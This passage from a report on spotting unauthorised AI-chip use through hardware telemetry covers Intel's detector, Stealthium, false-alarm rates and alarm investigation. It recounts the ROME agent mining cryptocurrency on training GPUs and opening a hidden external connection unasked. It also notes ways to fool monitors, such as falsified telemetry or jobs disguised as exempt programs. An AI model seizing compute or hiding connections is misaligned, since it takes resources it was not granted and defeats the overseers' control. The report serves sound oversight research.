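Commercial security software has used hardware telemetry for several years, but on CPUs. Intel's Threat Detection Technology, introduced in 2018, reads a processor's performance counters and uses machine learning to look for patterns typical of certain kinds of malware. In 2021, Microsoft added it to Defender for Endpoint, its security software for businesses, to detect cryptocurrency miners. Intel also promotes it for detecting ransomware.

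The technology supplements ordinary security software, which can also examine a suspicious program's files and behaviour before blocking it. This is close to the first filter Demme and colleagues had suggested. Mining should be easier to detect this way than ransomware, because mining is repetitive and ransomware resembles legitimate encryption.

SE Labs, a company that tests security products, reported in 2023 that computers with Intel's technology detected more ransomware than security software did alone. Intel commissioned the test, which makes it weaker evidence. The test also covered business PCs, where the CPU runs the malware. In an AI data centre, most computation runs on GPUs, and Pott, Gulmezoglu and Eisenbarth found that CPU counters could not reveal a GPU miner. Intel's product is therefore a precedent for selling this kind of detector, but it provides little evidence about monitoring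 accelerators.

### Stealthium

SecurityWeek's *Stealthium Targets Security Blind Spots in AI Accelerators and Neo-Clouds* describes a start-up that is trying to sell a security product for AI chips. It looks for attacks on neo-clouds, which are cloud companies that specialise in AI. The accelerators it aims to cover include non-GPU chips from Google, Groq and Cerebras.

Cloud providers usually monitor their customers, but Stealthium lets customers monitor the provider. Its agent runs in the customer's systems and checks telemetry from the provider for signs of a compromise in the provider's machines. The customer might discover an intruder before the provider does. However, the agent cannot observe activity inside the accelerators, and an intruder with full control of the provider's machine might be able to falsify the telemetry before it reaches the customer.

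The company's adviser Chris Hosking says that an intruder could, among other things, access a model's weights, alter its behavior or mine cryptocurrency. These would affect hardware readings differently. Mining adds a heavy load, and copying weights should add traffic while the copying lasts. Altering a model would probably not show up in the readings, although the agent might detect the preceding break-in.

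SecurityWeek says Stealthium would detect attacks like Januscape, malware that exploited a flaw in nested virtualisation (running one virtual machine inside another). The article describes no test of this and gives no detection rate, false-positive rate or list of the readings the agent uses. Without this information, a customer cannot tell whether the product works any better than watching for sudden changes in power or network traffic.

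### A mining incident at Alibaba

The best-known case of AI chips being diverted without permission involved an AI agent called ROME. *Let It Flow*, a technical report published at the end of 2025 by researchers working with Alibaba, describes how the agent used the project's GPUs to mine cryptocurrency during its training, although nobody had asked it to. The agent also opened a hidden connection to a computer outside the company's network.

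Alibaba Cloud's firewall issued alerts about attempts to reach internal systems and network traffic resembling cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as an outside intruder or a badly configured firewall. They then compared the times of the alerts with system records and the log of the agent's actions, and found that the suspicious traffic occurred when the agent was running code.

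The incident shows that the threat is real, but it is not evidence that GPU monitoring works. The GPUs were allocated for reinforcement learning, so their readings would have varied widely even without mining. A detector that learned its baseline during the same runs might also have treated the mining as normal.

A firewall would be less useful against hidden training than against cryptocurrency mining. Miners usually have to contact other computers on the internet to receive work and submit results, but an operator who trains a model in its own data centre can keep all the traffic inside the building.

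No public report appears to describe misuse in a data centre that was first detected through accelerator readings. This is only weak evidence against the method, because companies often keep security incidents private and few seem to search their telemetry for misuse.

### False alarms across 10,000 GPUs

A provider that did start searching would quickly face false alarms. If it ran Rahman and Tajdari's classifier on 10,000 GPUs, none of which was training a model, the classifier's 3.06% false-positive rate would produce about 88.1 false flags per GPU each day, or about 881,000 across the fleet.

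The provider could reduce this with a rule similar to Kimpson's, which raises an alarm only when several windows close together look suspicious. For instance, it could divide the day into blocks of five windows and require at least three flags in a block. Each block would last two and a half minutes, which gives 576 blocks per GPU per day. If every window had an independent chance p = 0.0306 of a false flag, the chance of a false alarm in one block would be:

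10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ = 0.000274

The three terms are the chances of exactly three, four and five flags. Across the fleet, this would produce about 1,600 false alarms a day (0.000274 × 576 × 10,000), a reduction of more than 99%.

The calculation is too optimistic, because a classifier that mistakes a program for training in one window will probably make the same mistake in the next. The table compares three ways in which the same 881,000 false flags could be spread over the fleet:

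| Where the false flags occur | False flags per day | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over all 10,000 GPUs | 881,000 | 1,600 |
| On 1,000 GPUs, in 30.6% of their windows | 881,000 | 98,600 |
| On 306 GPUs, in every window | 881,000 | 176,000 |

All three fleets have an average false-positive rate of 3.06%, but the last has over 100 times as many alarms as the first. A stricter rule requiring all five windows in a block to be flagged would not solve this, because the last fleet would still have 176,000 false alarms a day, compared with about one a week for the first.

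Rahman and Tajdari do not report how their errors were distributed, so it is unclear which row best describes their classifier. Other results suggest that errors persist. When Kimpson tested a version of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier on new recordings, the classifier labelled every window of permitted prefill as training. A monitor whose reference omitted idling was in alarm for nearly all the time the GPU was idle.

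Investigating the GPUs with the most alarms first would not necessarily help either. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier flagged 42.6% of windows on average for the hardest family of disguises. If those flags were independent, a GPU running such a disguise would raise about 209 alarms a day. Each of the 306 wrongly flagged GPUs in the table's last row would raise 576, so investigators would check those GPUs first.

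Persistent errors are at least easier to explain. If all 306 GPUs were running the same document-processing program, one investigation could clear them all. The provider could then refit the classifier with recordings of that program, or exempt the program from future alarms. Fleet Intelligence already lets customers mute maintenance alerts in a similar way. An exemption would be riskier in a misuse detector, because anyone who learned of it could try to make a training job resemble the exempt program.

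### Investigating an alarm

Maintenance alarms are comparatively easy to check. If a GPU seems faulty, an engineer can move its work elsewhere, run a diagnostic program and replace the part if it fails. If the alarm was mistaken, one machine loses some working time. Even so, NVIDIA advises operators to reduce their telemetry to a short list of alerts on a single dashboard, because operators don't need every measurement from every product.

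No diagnostic program can settle whether somebody was training a model an hour ago. A cloud provider would have to establish what the job was, probably in stages:

1. It would check that the readings were complete and that a software fault had not caused the alarm.
2. It would find out from the scheduler which customer had the GPU, what work they had declared and whether they had recently changed their software.
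3. It would look at the other GPUs in the same job and at the traffic between them. Hidden training on many GPUs should leave signs on more than one of them.
4. If the alarm was still unexplained, it would ask the customer, and might need to see logs or code.

Software that links hardware readings to jobs, as Minerva does, could automate much of the first three stages. It could also combine alarms from the same job, so that wrongly flagging a program running on 500 GPUs would lead to one investigation instead of 500.

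Without such automation, the provider would need 33 people working eight-hour days to review the 1,600 daily alarms from one fleet of 10,000 GPUs, assuming each alarm took ten minutes.

The last stage is the hardest to speed up. A provider that promises not to look at its customers' code or data would have to ask them to reveal some of it, and most of the customers it asked would have done nothing wrong. A customer might reasonably refuse, or take longer to answer than the job takes to finish. The provider would then have to decide, based on little more than the original readings, whether to suspend a paying customer, report them to a regulator or let the job continue.
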